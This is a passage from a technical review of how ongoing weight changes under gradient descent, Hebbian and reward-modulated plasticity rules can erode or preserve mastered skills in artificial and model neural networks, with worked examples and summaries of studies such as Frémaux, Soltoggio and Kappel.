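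With many weights, the fluctuation is confined in only some directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) splits the motion into steps away from the set of solutions and steps along it. Steps away from the set raise the loss, so later training reverses them. Steps along it leave the loss unchanged and are not reversed, so the weights drift increasingly far from where they were.

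The wandering can have a preferred direction. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analysed training with random errors in the targets. Rapid fluctuation around the set of solutions produces a slow, steady movement along it, towards places where the loss curves less. The speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate $\eta$, so the movement becomes substantial only over about $1/\eta^2$ steps, or 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. The theory is exact only for vanishingly small learning rates.

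In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard, fully trained image-recognition networks whose performance had levelled off and trained them for ten more passes through the same data. The size of each step stayed nearly constant, and the distance from the starting weights kept growing as a power of the number of steps.

Hebbian networks also wander in this way. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, applied Oja's rule to a network with 50 inputs and 30 outputs, long after it had found the 30 directions in which its inputs varied most. Its responses to the same inputs went on changing. At the solution, the rule gives

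$$\Delta W = \eta\,W\,x_{\parallel}\,x_{\perp}^{\top}$$

where $x_{\parallel}$ is the part of the input that the network represents and $x_{\perp}$ the part that it has learned to ignore. An input with only one of these parts causes no change. An input with both disturbs the weights, so the drift was faster when the ignored part of the inputs was stronger or had more dimensions. It is also very sensitive to the learning rate: halving the rate makes the drift eight times slower.

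The network represented the same 30 directions throughout, and this kind of drift can leave a practised skill intact. Skills that are not being practised are at greater risk.

### Damage to unpractised skills

Practice corrects errors only on the skill being practised. For example, a neuron with two weights might output "yes" if its weighted sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. Skill A is to output "yes" for the input (1, 1), and skill B is to output "no" for (1, 0). With weights of (−1, 3), the sums are 2 and −1, so both outputs are correct.

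The network is then trained only on A, with the cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Both inputs are 1, so both weights rise by the same amount at each step, and after about 250 steps they reach (0, 4). The network answers A correctly throughout, so a rule that updated the weights only after mistakes would never have moved them. Its confidence in A rises from 88 to 98 per cent, but the sum for B is now zero, and any further training on A makes the answer to B wrong.

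How to classify the damage to B depends on how the experimenter measures mastery of A, though the damage is the same either way. If the measure is the loss on A, which is still falling, then the network is still learning A and the damage is ordinary interference. If the measure is whether the answers on A are correct, which they were from the start, then the change is drift.

The earlier formula for damage to an old task, half the curvature times the squared distance moved, depends only on the change in the weights, so it also applies to drift. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a formula of this kind is exact for networks in which only the last layer changes. A hundred equal steps in one direction do 10,000 times the damage of a single step, while a hundred in random directions do only about 100 times the damage. Steady growth, as under a Hebbian rule, therefore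 does more damage than noise with the same step size.

Agents that learn from reward provide some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022), an agent learned to cross a simulated obstacle course, always starting from the same corner. Every 20 rounds of training, the experimenters tested it from a position three squares away, near a row of spikes. Over 30 runs, agents with a standard memory of recent experience learned early on to finish from both positions, but lost the ability to finish from the second as practice from the corner continued. The proposed explanation is that the agents had learned to avoid the spikes, so their recent experience contained little about that area. Agents that kept a separate store of experiences near the spikes did not lose this ability.

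*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found that an agent can forget a danger because it has become good at avoiding it. In the simplest test, the agent is on a hill, where standing higher earns more reward but going over the top ends the game. The agent, a deep Q-network that estimates the future reward of each possible action, soon learned to stay away from the edge. With continued training, it began moving uphill from every position and fell.

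Once the agent avoids the edge, the edge makes up a tiny share of its training data, while the reward for height still encourages it to climb. Showing the network its past falls more often did not help, but adding a second network that learned to recognise and penalise the states shortly before a fall solved the problem. This is consistent with the obstacle course result, where the separate store held up to 50 steps leading to each event. In both studies the agents were still exploring and updating their estimates, so neither cleanly tests drift after mastery.

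Continued training can also harm the skill being practised. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that PPO, a popular reward-based algorithm, gradually got worse at several, but not all, simulated robot tasks when training went on long enough. Capping the size of the weights prevented the decline, which suggests that weight growth was part of the cause.

### Plasticity left on in 50,000 networks

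The largest direct test of a Hebbian rule on networks that already work comes from Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*. They generated 50,000 small networks from random "genomes", sets of 54 numbers that control a simulated process of cell division and wiring. Each network then had to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard task called CartPole, with one point for every time step up to 500. The experimenters first scored each network with its weights fixed. They then scored it with plasticity on, under the rule

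$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,x_i\,x_j - \lambda\,w_{ij}$$

which is the Hebbian rule with passive decay. They tried 75 combinations of learning rate and decay on every network, including negative, anti-Hebbian rates.

| Group, by score with fixed weights | Networks | Harm rate | Improved under best individual setting | Average gain under that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (below 200) | 47,638 | 1.3% | 15% | 2.2 points |
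| Low-mid (200 to 350) | 1,235 | 18.5% | 50% | 35.7 points |
| High-mid (350 to 450) | 256 | 42.0% | 93% | 60.6 points |
| Near-perfect (450 to 475) | 102 | 48.5% | 84% | 22.5 points |

Plasticity more often harmed networks that started out better. Under the worst settings, which combined a positive learning rate with no decay, as in the one-weight example, the competent networks lost 85 to 120 points on average. A decay rate of 0.01 cut the harm rate to between a third and an eighth of its level without decay, and only slightly reduced the best gains.

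Anti-Hebbian rates clearly outperformed Hebbian ones in the three middle groups. Medvid and colleagues suggest that anti-Hebbian rates prevent runaway growth, though their evidence is only correlational. The advantage was even larger in randomly wired networks, so it doesn't depend on how the networks were grown.

These results show that a plasticity rule with no term for success can damage a working network, but they are weaker evidence about forgetting. The networks' skills came from how they grew rather than from training, so plasticity could not have erased anything they had learned. Part of the rise in harm also follows from the scoring, because a network that scores 460 can gain at most 40 points but lose up to 460, while one that scores 20 can lose at most 20.

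The networks most at risk also had much to gain. With the best setting for each network, 93 per cent of the high-mid group improved, and many reached a perfect or nearly perfect score. But a setting that suited one network often harmed another. Using a single setting for all lost between 52 and 100 per cent of the possible gain, depending on the group. Among the 769 networks that already scored 475 or more, no shared setting gave any benefit, and even with individual tuning only a fifth improved.

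The results were similar on a second task, Acrobot, in which the network swings up a two-jointed arm. More than 90 per cent of the working networks improved with individual tuning, but no single setting helped the average network. The best learning rates were 10 to 100 times smaller than on CartPole, so a rate that is safe for one task may be destructive for another.

Medvid and colleagues also tested plasticity that starts only when it is needed. In 2,362 of the better CartPole networks, they kept the weights fixed for the first 200 steps, then switched plasticity on at the same moment as they doubled gravity or made the pole ten times heavier. With individual tuning, this kept 66 to 69 per cent of the benefit of having plasticity on throughout. Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting after the change, although plasticity during the stable period also helped. The experimenters chose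 when to switch plasticity on, because the rule had no reward term that could have triggered it.

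## How can reward-modulated plasticity cause forgetting?

A success signal ties weight changes to reward, but it does not by itself protect a mastered skill. A reward-modulated rule can gradually degrade the skill through bias or diffusion. Bias is a steady push on the weights that is unrelated to which behaviour earned the reward. Diffusion is the build-up of random changes that average to zero but still carry the weights further from their original values over time.

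### Bias in the average weight change

Suppose a rule changes a weight by $\Delta w = M e$ at the end of each trial, where $M$ is the success signal and $e$ is the eligibility trace at that moment. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, worked out what such a rule does on average over many trials. Each quantity equals its mean plus a deviation from the mean:

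$$\Delta w = \big(\langle M\rangle + \delta M\big)\big(\langle e\rangle + \delta e\big)$$

The deviations average zero, so only two terms survive when we multiply this out and take the average:

$$\langle \Delta w\rangle = \mathrm{Cov}(M, e) + \langle M\rangle\,\langle e\rangle$$

The covariance is positive if the connection tends to be more active on trials that turn out well, and negative if it tends to be more active on those that turn out badly. It is the only part of the average change that depends on how behaviour and reward are related. The product of the two means, called the unsupervised bias, is the average change under the Hebbian rule alone multiplied by the average success signal.

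The bias can easily outweigh the covariance. Suppose a network earns a reward of 1 on half its trials and 0 on the rest, and the success signal is the raw reward. One connection has an average trace of 0.4 on the successful trials and 0.6 on the failures, so it ought to weaken. The covariance is −0.05, but the bias is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the weight grows by 0.2 per trial on average, before scaling by the learning rate. If the success signal is instead the reward minus its mean, the bias disappears and the weight shrinks by 0.05 per trial on average.

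With raw reward, the problem is worst once the network has mastered the task. It then earns the full reward on every trial, so the covariance is exactly zero and only the bias remains. The bias is also at its strongest, because the raw reward is at its maximum. *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* (Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass, 2008) derives the same result in a different way, showing that when the reward signal is constant, the rule reduces to the underlying Hebbian one, with the reward as a factor in the learning rate. The weights then grow past their correct values, as described in the previous section.

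A designer can remove the bias by making the success signal average zero, usually by subtracting the expected reward, or by choosing a rule whose trace averages zero.

### How large an offset stops learning

Frémaux and colleagues measured how close to zero the average success signal has to be. Their main test used R-STDP, the reward-modulated version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). STDP is a Hebbian rule for neurons that communicate in brief pulses called spikes. It strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sending neuron fires shortly after. Frémaux and Gerstner write the success signal in R-STDP as $R - b$, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline.

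In the experiment, five output neurons shared 50 inputs and had to fire at particular moments within a one-second trial. The input was the same in every trial. The target firing times came from a second network with randomly chosen weights, so a good solution existed. After each trial, the simulation scored each neuron by how many spikes had to be added, deleted or shifted to match its target. It averaged the five scores into one reward between 0 and 1, which all connections received.

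The success signal was the reward minus a running average of recent rewards, plus a constant offset. With an offset of zero, R-STDP learned the target well within 5,000 trials. An offset of about 0.25 standard deviations of the reward, positive or negative, was enough to prevent learning. With an offset of −0.4 standard deviations, the network finished below its starting score.

The errors were consistent with the bias. STDP without reward makes neurons fire earlier and earlier when the same input pattern keeps recurring. Networks with a positive offset fired their first spike too early whatever the target was, while those with a negative offset, which reverses the rule, fired it too late. R-STDP still failed when the learning rate was cut to 6 per cent of its original value and 80,000 trials were allowed. It also failed with softer limits on the weights or a different balance between strengthening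 and weakening. The result was similar when the reward depended only on the number of spikes.

These networks started from uniform weights and had learned nothing beforehand, so a fall below the starting score is not forgetting in the sense used here. A second experiment, with two patterns, comes closer to showing forgetting.

### One baseline for two tasks

A running average of the reward keeps the success signal centred on zero if there is only one task. If trials of tasks A and B come in random order, the baseline settles halfway between their average rewards, and the average success signal on A trials is

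$$\langle M\rangle_A = \bar{R}_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{R}_A + \bar{R}_B\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{R}_A - \bar{R}_B\big)$$

The bias on B trials has the same size and the opposite sign. If A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.8, the baseline is 0.7, and the success signal averages −0.1 on A and +0.1 on B. The signal averages zero over all trials, but it is biased within each task. If 0.6 is the best possible average on A, the bias remains even after the network has mastered both tasks.

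Frémaux and colleagues found that such differences amplify themselves. In one simulation, a network trained by R-STDP with a shared baseline at first improved on both patterns, because their rewards happened to be about equal. After about 4,000 trials, a small gap opened between the rewards. Performance then fell to its level before learning and did not recover. Interference from a new task cannot explain the loss, because the tasks and the rule had stayed the same and the network had kept practicing both tasks. This is the most direct example here of a network losing a skill because of reward-modulated bias, although the improvement was brief and the network had probably not mastered the tasks. Frémaux and colleagues chose to show this run because it failed relatively late.

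R-STDP learned both patterns once it had a critic that kept a separate running average of reward for each one. In larger tests it learned at least 32 patterns, all of which a single set of weights could produce. Networks trained on more than one pattern without this critic did worse than a network whose weights stayed fixed at their uniform starting value.

The critic in these simulations was only bookkeeping, since the program recorded which pattern it had shown. A critic in a brain or a robot would have to learn its predictions, and it could not learn them by R-STDP because R-STDP works only once accurate predictions exist. Frémaux and colleagues regard this as a strong objection to R-STDP as a model of learning in the brain, though the critic could learn by some other rule.

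Training in blocks also worked. In a more demanding test, 200 output neurons learned to trace two movements through space. R-STDP with a simple running average did as well as R-STDP with a critic when the task stayed the same for 500 trials at a time and the breaks between blocks were long enough to reset the average. Mixing the tasks protects a network from interference, but it can bias R-STDP if the tasks share a baseline. The two tasks interfered little in this experiment, because each had 150 input neurons of its own and shared only 50 with the other, and the two movements lay in perpendicular planes.

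People may have a similar difficulty. They improve with practice at most fine visual judgements, but not when training mixes certain similar kinds of stimulus. Herzog, Aberg and colleagues (2012), in *Perceptual learning, roving and the unsupervised bias*, attribute this failure to a critic that cannot estimate the reward for each kind separately. Mixing dissimilar kinds does no harm, which is consistent with the critic distinguishing them. Higgins and Sprekeler (2017), in *A model of perceptual learning, biases, and roving*, made the model more realistic and found that the added features tended to counteract the bias, so it is unclear whether the bias is strong enough to explain the human results.

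### A rule without bias

The other way to remove the bias is to make the trace average zero. The R-max rule, which theorists derived from the goal of increasing reward, does this by recording how a neuron's firing differs from what was likely. Leaving out a constant, its contribution to the trace is

$$H_{ij} = (Y_i - \rho_i)\,\tilde{x}_j$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the receiving neuron fires in a short time step and 0 if it doesn't, $\rho_i$ is its probability of firing, and $\tilde{x}_j$ is the recent effect of the input on that neuron. If the probability is 0.3 and the input's effect is 1, the contribution to the trace is 0.7 when the neuron fires and −0.3 when it doesn't. The average contribution is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, and it is zero for any input. Because the mean trace is zero, the average success signal causes no bias, however large it is.

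R-max learned the spike-timing task despite offsets that kept R-STDP from learning it, and it learned two patterns with a shared baseline. Its performance declined gradually as the offset grew, but a lower learning rate compensated for this, which was not the case with R-STDP.

Slower learning reduces the damage from noise but not from bias, because the effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of trials, while random spread grows only with the square root. A network with a tenth of the learning rate needs about ten times as many trials to learn the same thing. Over those trials, bias moves a weight just as far as before, but the random spread is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

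R-max requires each connection to register the receiving neuron's probability of firing as well as its spikes. Experiments on real synapses show roughly the right pattern, with synapses weakening more as the neuron comes closer to firing. But it isn't clear that strengthening and weakening cancel as exactly as R-max requires. This cancellation also prevents R-max from learning without reward.

### Diffusion

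An unbiased rule can still change the weights on every trial. Suppose a network has mastered its task and receives a raw reward of 1 each time. In the R-max example, the weight then rises by 0.7 times the learning rate when the neuron fires and falls by 0.3 times the learning rate when it doesn't. The changes average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.46 times the learning rate. The general formula is

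$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta w) = \big\langle (R-b)^2 e^2 \big\rangle - \big\langle (R-b)\,e \big\rangle^2$$

In this example, a baseline $b$ of exactly 1 would stop the changes altogether. If the reward varies from trial to trial, the changes will still have some variance. Frémaux and colleagues showed that the average reward is usually close to the baseline that minimises this variance, which is why a critic improved even R-max. A critic therefore removes the bias from R-STDP and reduces the random changes under either rule, more so as the reward becomes more predictable.

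As with the noise in gradient descent, practice tends to reverse random weight changes that make performance worse, but not those that leave it unchanged. A weight that doesn't affect the current reward therefore follows a random walk. This often happens to the weights behind an old skill that the network is not practising.

Soltoggio (2014), in *Short-term plasticity as cause-effect hypothesis testing in distal reward learning*, showed the effect by simulating a single weight during learning from delayed rewards. If food arrives a few seconds after the action that earned it, the connections that were active in between also carry traces, and the reward changes them too. The simulated weight belonged to a connection that had nothing to do with the reward but was sometimes active shortly before one. It started at 0.5 and had to stay between 0 and 1. Each of 1,000 rewards changed it by a random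 amount drawn uniformly from −0.06 to 0.06.

An amount drawn this way has a standard deviation of $0.12/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.035. If we ignore the limits, the total of 1,000 independent changes has a standard deviation of

$$0.035 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.1$$

which is more than the weight's entire range. About 210 updates are enough to bring the standard deviation to 0.5, the distance from the starting point to either limit. Soltoggio assumed one such coincidence every five minutes, so this would take about 17 hours. In the simulation the weight wandered between zero and its maximum, and its final value carried no useful information about where it had started. When the coincidences stopped, it stayed where it happened to be.

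Soltoggio chose the size of these updates for illustration, and no network produced them. The speed of diffusion in a real network depends on the learning rate, the activity and how often rewards arrive. Irrelevant activity also disturbed the weights in Pashakhanloo's Hebbian network. Pashakhanloo proposes testing this in animals by having them pick out one smell among a controlled number of distracting ones.

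Noise can also degrade a skill that a network is still practising. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, analysed rules that try out small random changes and keep those that reduce the error. The average update points in the right direction whatever baseline the rule uses, so there is no bias. For a linear network, the expected error $E$ after trial $n$ follows

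$$\langle E_n\rangle = a\,\langle E_{n-1}\rangle + b$$

In this equation, $a$ is a factor below 1 if learning works, and $b$ is the error that random changes add with each update. The error settles at $b/(1-a)$. For example, with $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.001$, it settles at 0.1. A network that begins with perfect weights gets worse until its error reaches the same level, because the experimental changes cause errors and the rule responds to them.

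The factor $a$ also shows why the learning rate matters:

$$a = 1 - 2\eta\alpha^2 + \eta^2\alpha^4\,(MN + 2)$$

where $\alpha^2$ is the strength of the inputs, $M$ now stands for the number of outputs, and $N$ is the number of independent inputs. The improvement is proportional to the learning rate and the harm from noise to its square. At more than twice the best learning rate, $a$ exceeds 1 and the error grows from trial to trial.

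Züge and colleagues compared two such rules, weight perturbation and node perturbation. Weight perturbation randomly changes every weight, including those whose inputs are silent in the current task, so those weights keep drifting. Node perturbation adds a random change to a neuron's total input and uses an eligibility trace to assign the result to individual weights. The trace is zero for a silent input, so its weight does not change. Node perturbation would therefore protect an old skill that has its own inputs, but not one that shares inputs with the current task.

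*On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning* (2022) shows that node perturbation is always unstable in a linear network with one hidden layer if the network cannot match its target exactly. Diffusion eventually makes the weights very large, which does not happen under ordinary gradient descent. Normalising the weights prevents this but biases the rule.

### A weight in two parts

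Soltoggio's solution to diffusion was to divide each weight into a short-term part, which changes with every reward, and a long-term part, which changes only when the evidence is strong. The rule, called Hypothesis Testing Plasticity, treats the short-term part as a guess about whether a connection leads to reward:

$$\dot{w}_{\mathrm{st}} = -\frac{w_{\mathrm{st}}}{\tau_{\mathrm{st}}} + M e, \qquad \dot{w}_{\mathrm{lt}} = \rho\,\Theta(w_{\mathrm{st}} - \Psi), \qquad w = w_{\mathrm{st}} + w_{\mathrm{lt}}$$

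The short-term part $w_{\mathrm{st}}$ changes by the usual product of success signal and trace, but also decays with a time constant $\tau_{\mathrm{st}}$ of eight hours. The function $\Theta$ is 1 if the short-term part exceeds a threshold $\Psi$ of 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Above the threshold, the long-term part $w_{\mathrm{lt}}$ grows at a rate $\rho$ that would take it from 0 to 1 in half an hour. The network's behaviour depends on the sum of both parts.

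The decay stops the random walk from spreading indefinitely. With the same random updates every five minutes and an eight-hour time constant, the standard deviation of the short-term part levels off at about 0.24, again ignoring the limits, so the threshold is almost four standard deviations from zero. A connection that really does lead to reward reaches the threshold through repeated rewards. If each reward adds about 0.05, the connection needs around 20, with few failures in between.

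The success signal also has a small negative value when no reward is present, so a connection that is active without leading to reward weakens. This counteracts a kind of superstition, in which a strong connection makes its action more frequent, the action more often happens to precede an unrelated reward, and the connection strengthens further. Soltoggio found that this feedback made the older single-weight rule poor at separating useful connections from useless ones.

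The main test used a network with 300 stimuli, 30 actions, and one connection for each of the 9,000 stimulus-action pairs. It ran through three scenarios of 24 simulated hours each. In each scenario, ten pairs earned a reward that varied in size and arrived one to four seconds late. The stimuli for those ten pairs were absent from the next scenario, while 270 other stimuli appeared throughout.

The network with one part per weight learned each scenario but gradually lost the earlier ones. After 72 hours, its strong weights represented only the ten pairs of the third scenario. The network with two parts per weight retained all 30 pairs. The short-term parts of its old weights faded once their stimuli were gone, but the long-term parts stayed. When the first scenario returned for another 24 hours, the single-weight network had to relearn it from scratch, whereas the two-part network earned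 rewards at a high rate immediately. None of the other 8,970 connections had acquired a long-term weight. In a separate run of 12 simulated days, the strongest of the unrewarded connections stayed around 0.5, well below the threshold.

The experiment does not show that diffusion caused the forgetting, because the network used raw reward, without subtracting expected reward, and bias could also have contributed. The old weights in the single-weight network dropped to low values. Diffusion alone would more likely have scattered them over the whole range, with an average near the middle, so something probably also pushed them down.

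A likely source of that push is a feature of the single-weight rule that weakens a connection when the activity of its two neurons doesn't match. Soltoggio left this feature out of the two-part rule and added the negative signal when reward is absent. Some of the advantage may therefore come from these changes rather than from the number of parts. The test also never paired old stimuli with new correct answers, which made old memories easier to keep.

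In the basic version of the rule, long-term weights can only grow. This suits a world where rewards never change, but it makes a mistaken or outdated association permanent. Soltoggio proposed adding a mirror image of the consolidation step:

$$\dot{w}_{\mathrm{lt}} = -\rho\,\Theta(-w_{\mathrm{st}} - \Psi)$$

The long-term part now shrinks when the short-term part falls below −0.95, which means the connection has repeatedly gone unrewarded or has led to punishment. This worked in a simulation of a single weight. In preliminary tests on the full network, unlearning slowed over time because the network chose the punished actions less often and so received less negative feedback on them.

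The rule also depends on a clear gap between useful and useless connections. Soltoggio expected it to fail if rewards are so frequent that nearly every connection is active before a reward, or if learning is so fast that a few coincidences can bring a connection to the threshold.

### Other models of reward learning

Plain R-STDP also causes problems in some other models. Skorheim, Lonjers and Bazhenov (2014), in *A Spiking Network Model of Decision Making Employing Rewarded STDP*, simulated an animal foraging for food. R-STDP alone did not produce good decisions, partly because the weights did not stay balanced. With mechanisms that balanced each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections, the network performed well and remained stable even after considerable damage to its connections.

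Bias can, however, coexist with reward learning. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning* (Kerr, Grayden and colleagues, 2014) models experiments in which monkeys earned food by making a single neuron fire faster. In standard R-STDP, reward scales strengthening and weakening equally. If the two balance at the average reward, they balance at every other level, so reward cannot raise the firing rate. Kerr and colleagues let reward increase strengthening more than weakening, as some experiments with dopamine suggest. The unsupervised part then held the neuron at a stable resting rate, and reward raised the rate further.

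When the rewards stopped after 45 simulated minutes, the firing rate fell back to its resting level, as it did in the monkeys. Under R-max, which has no bias to bring it back down, the rate stayed high. In this model, the bias keeps the network stable but also erases what it has learned once the rewards end. Such forgetting may be useful in an animal whose habit is no longer rewarded, but it is a fault in a robot that needs to keep its skills when rewards stop during a pause in training.

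Frémaux and colleagues describe a case where bias is useful. If the most active neuron determines an animal's next action and rewards are rare, a bias toward strengthening whatever was active before a reward reinforces the right connections. Their claim is that biased rules cannot solve a broad range of tasks, not that they always fail.

Legenstein and colleagues found little sign of damage in a large network whose success signal averaged zero. The network had 4,000 neurons and 142,813 plastic connections. All the connections received the same reward signal whenever one chosen neuron fired. Over 20 simulated minutes, that neuron's rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes per second. The other neurons kept their firing rates, although their weights kept changing. Their theory predicts this, because the average weight change is close to zero for any neuron whose activity is unrelated to the reward.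 This is evidence against rapid disruption by diffusion. But 20 minutes is much shorter than Soltoggio's three days, and steady firing rates do not prove that a network would have kept a particular skill.

The strongest evidence that bias can be harmless comes from Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*. The model chooses between two options according to which of two groups of neurons is more active, and each group has its own weight. The average change of weight $i$ is

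$$\langle\Delta W_i\rangle \approx \eta\,\big(\mathrm{Cov}[R, N_i] + \gamma\,\langle R\rangle\langle N\rangle\big)$$

where $N_i$ is the activity of the neurons that feed group $i$, and $\gamma$ measures how incompletely the rule subtracts the means. With exact subtraction, $\gamma$ is zero and the weights stay roughly constant. When Loewenstein made the subtraction 10 per cent too small, the weights grew steadily, and once the model included a decay term they settled at a very different value.

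With exact subtraction, the model chooses each option in proportion to its share of the rewards, a pattern psychologists call the matching law. A small error in the subtraction made the model choose the better option only slightly less often than the law predicts. The error biases both weights upward by about the same amount, and the choice depends on which group is more active, so most of the bias cancels out.

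The spike-timing networks lacked this protection because a neuron's firing time depends on many weights at once, so a common push on them shifts the timing. Even Loewenstein's model is protected only if the weights decay gradually, with a decay that grows with the weight. If the weights grow freely up to a hard ceiling, both weights end up there and the model's choices become random. An imperfect subtraction also makes the choices more sensitive to any built-in bias toward one option in the circuit that compares the two groups.

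## When does continued change leave a skill intact?

A skill survives continued weight change if the weights move only among settings that support it equally well. Most networks have many such settings because they have more weights than any one task constrains.

### Many solutions to one task

In the earlier two-weight network, task A was to output 1 for the input (1, 1), so only the sum of the weights matters. Any point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ solves the task, even (3, −2). The set of all weights that solve a task is called its solution manifold, where "manifold" means a smooth curve or surface, such as this line. The line runs in the flat direction of the curvature formula, so the weights can move any distance along it without damaging performance on task A.

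Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is now added to each weight at every step, while the network keeps practising A with the delta rule at a learning rate of 0.1. Each practice step removes a fifth of any error in the sum, so the sum stays near 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Practice does not correct changes in the difference between the weights, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 after 10,000 steps. The network therefore still performs well with weights far from where they began. If practice stops and the noise continues, the sum drifts as much as the difference does. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.14 after 100 steps and 1.4 after 10,000.

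Movement along this line is harmless only to task A. Task B requires $w_1$ to be zero, so the same movement ruins performance on B unless the network also practises B. If the network has to keep both skills, there is no direction in which its weights can change without harming at least one of them.

In networks with several layers, a harmless change to the weights often requires the layers to change together. Suppose a signal $x$ passes through two connections in a row, with weights $w$ and $a$, so the output is $a\,w\,x$. If the task is to multiply the input by 6, then $w = 3$ with $a = 2$ works, and so does $w = 2$ with $a = 3$. But if $w$ drifts from 3 to 2 while $a$ stays at 2, the network multiplies by 4. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates this in larger linear networks. As the weights drifted along the solution manifold, the network's output stayed the same, but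 a decoder fitted to the original hidden activity and left unchanged soon performed badly.

### A reward-based rule that never settles

Kappel, Legenstein and colleagues (2018) ran the most thorough test of a reward-modulated rule under constant random change in *A Dynamic Connectome Supports the Emergence of Stable Computational Function*. They wanted to explain how brains keep skills although their synapses never stop changing. In the measurements they tried to match, spontaneous processes accounted for 56 per cent of the change in synapses, and the history of neural activity for 36 per cent.

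In their model each possible connection has a parameter $\theta_i$. If it is positive, the connection exists and has the weight $e^{\theta_i - 3}$; otherwise the connection is absent. The parameter changes according to

$$d\theta_i = \beta\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p_S(\theta) + \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log V(\theta)\right)dt + \sqrt{2\beta T}\;dW_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate and $V$ is the network's expected reward with its current parameters. The term with $V$ moves each parameter in the direction that increases expected reward. The network estimates this term by multiplying a success signal by an eligibility trace. The trace has essentially the same form as in R-max, so it averages zero and causes no unsupervised bias. The prior, $p_S$, is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Regardless of reward, it pulls every parameter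 towards zero, much as passive decay does. The last term is a random step, and the temperature $T$ sets its size.

The success signal is the reward divided by its running average over about 50 seconds, plus a small constant. It averages about 1 even when the network has mastered the task, so it never switches learning off.

The parameters never converge because of the random steps. Kappel and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the network spends time in each parameter setting in proportion to $(p_S \times V)^{1/T}$. Performance stays good if well-rewarded settings make up most of this distribution, and a lower temperature concentrates it on the best ones.

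In the main experiment, a network of 60 excitatory and 20 inhibitory spiking neurons learned to move a lever after a cue. Ten neurons pushed the lever down and ten others pulled it up. The network received a reward if it moved the lever down past one threshold and then up past another within ten seconds. Every plastic connection received the same reward signal, and no signal identified which neurons controlled the lever. Performance improved sharply after about three simulated hours. After eight hours, the movement took 0.85 seconds on average. The parameters kept changing after performance levelled off.

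In a simpler task, the network learned to route two input patterns to two different targets. After the reward had levelled off, the parameters still moved at more than 80 per cent of their top speed. A single direction in parameter space explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in reward. The parameters moved mainly along that direction for the first four hours, and mainly along other directions afterwards.

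At 24 hours, the experimenters changed the cue and swapped the roles of the two groups that controlled the lever. The network needed about eight hours to return to a similar level of performance. It did significantly worse if the experimenters prevented connections from appearing or disappearing after the switch. Random change also helped the network recover. Without it (at a temperature of zero), recovery was incomplete, and movements still took about 2.5 seconds in a 96-hour run. Temperatures above 0.5 prevented recovery altogether.

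### What happens when the reward stops

In another run, Kappel and colleagues stopped the reward after 24 hours but let the synaptic changes continue. The network could still do the task reliably for more than five days, and forgetting began after day 6.

The equation helps to explain the delay. Without reward, each parameter follows roughly

$$d\theta_i = \frac{\beta}{\sigma^2}(\mu_i - \theta_i)\,dt + \sqrt{2\beta T}\;dW_i$$

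where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. The pull towards the mean acts over a time of $\sigma^2/\beta$. With $\sigma = 2$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ per second, this is 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days, which is close to the time the skill lasted. The random steps meanwhile spread each parameter around its mean with a standard deviation that approaches $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, or 0.63 at the temperature of 0.1 used here. A change of that size nearly doubles a weight or halves it. Both decay and diffusion could therefore have caused the forgetting, and the experiment does not separate them.

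Changing the prior prevented the loss. After four days, before any forgetting had begun, the experimenters set the mean of each parameter's prior to its current value and cut the standard deviation from 2 to 0.05. The noise stayed the same, but each parameter now returned to its learned value within minutes, with a typical deviation of 0.016, or 1.6 per cent of the weight. The network kept the skill for the rest of the 14 simulated days. This method resembles elastic weight consolidation, except that it holds all weights equally firmly. The pull towards the old values is 1,600 times stronger than before, so it would also hinder new learning.

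Continued reward can also preserve the skill, because it lets the plasticity rule reverse harmful changes. The theory implies that this repair can continue indefinitely, but most of the rewarded runs lasted only 48 hours, compared with 14 days for the run without reward.

This complicates the case for switching learning off once a skill is mastered. In an ordinary computer simulation, the weights stay fixed once the learning rule stops. In a brain, or any device whose connections change spontaneously, stopping only reward-driven learning would remove the process that repairs the skill while spontaneous changes continued to damage it.

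Skills that share connections with others should need the most repair. R&D World's *Balancing old and new skills* (2013) describes a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which noisy, highly plastic connections constantly explore different ways to perform the same skills. Robert Ajemian, who led the work, suggested that this exploration is why expert tennis players warm up for an hour before a match, while people hardly ever forget how to ride a bicycle, which has little in common with other skills. These examples are plausible but don't test the model.

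### Representational drift

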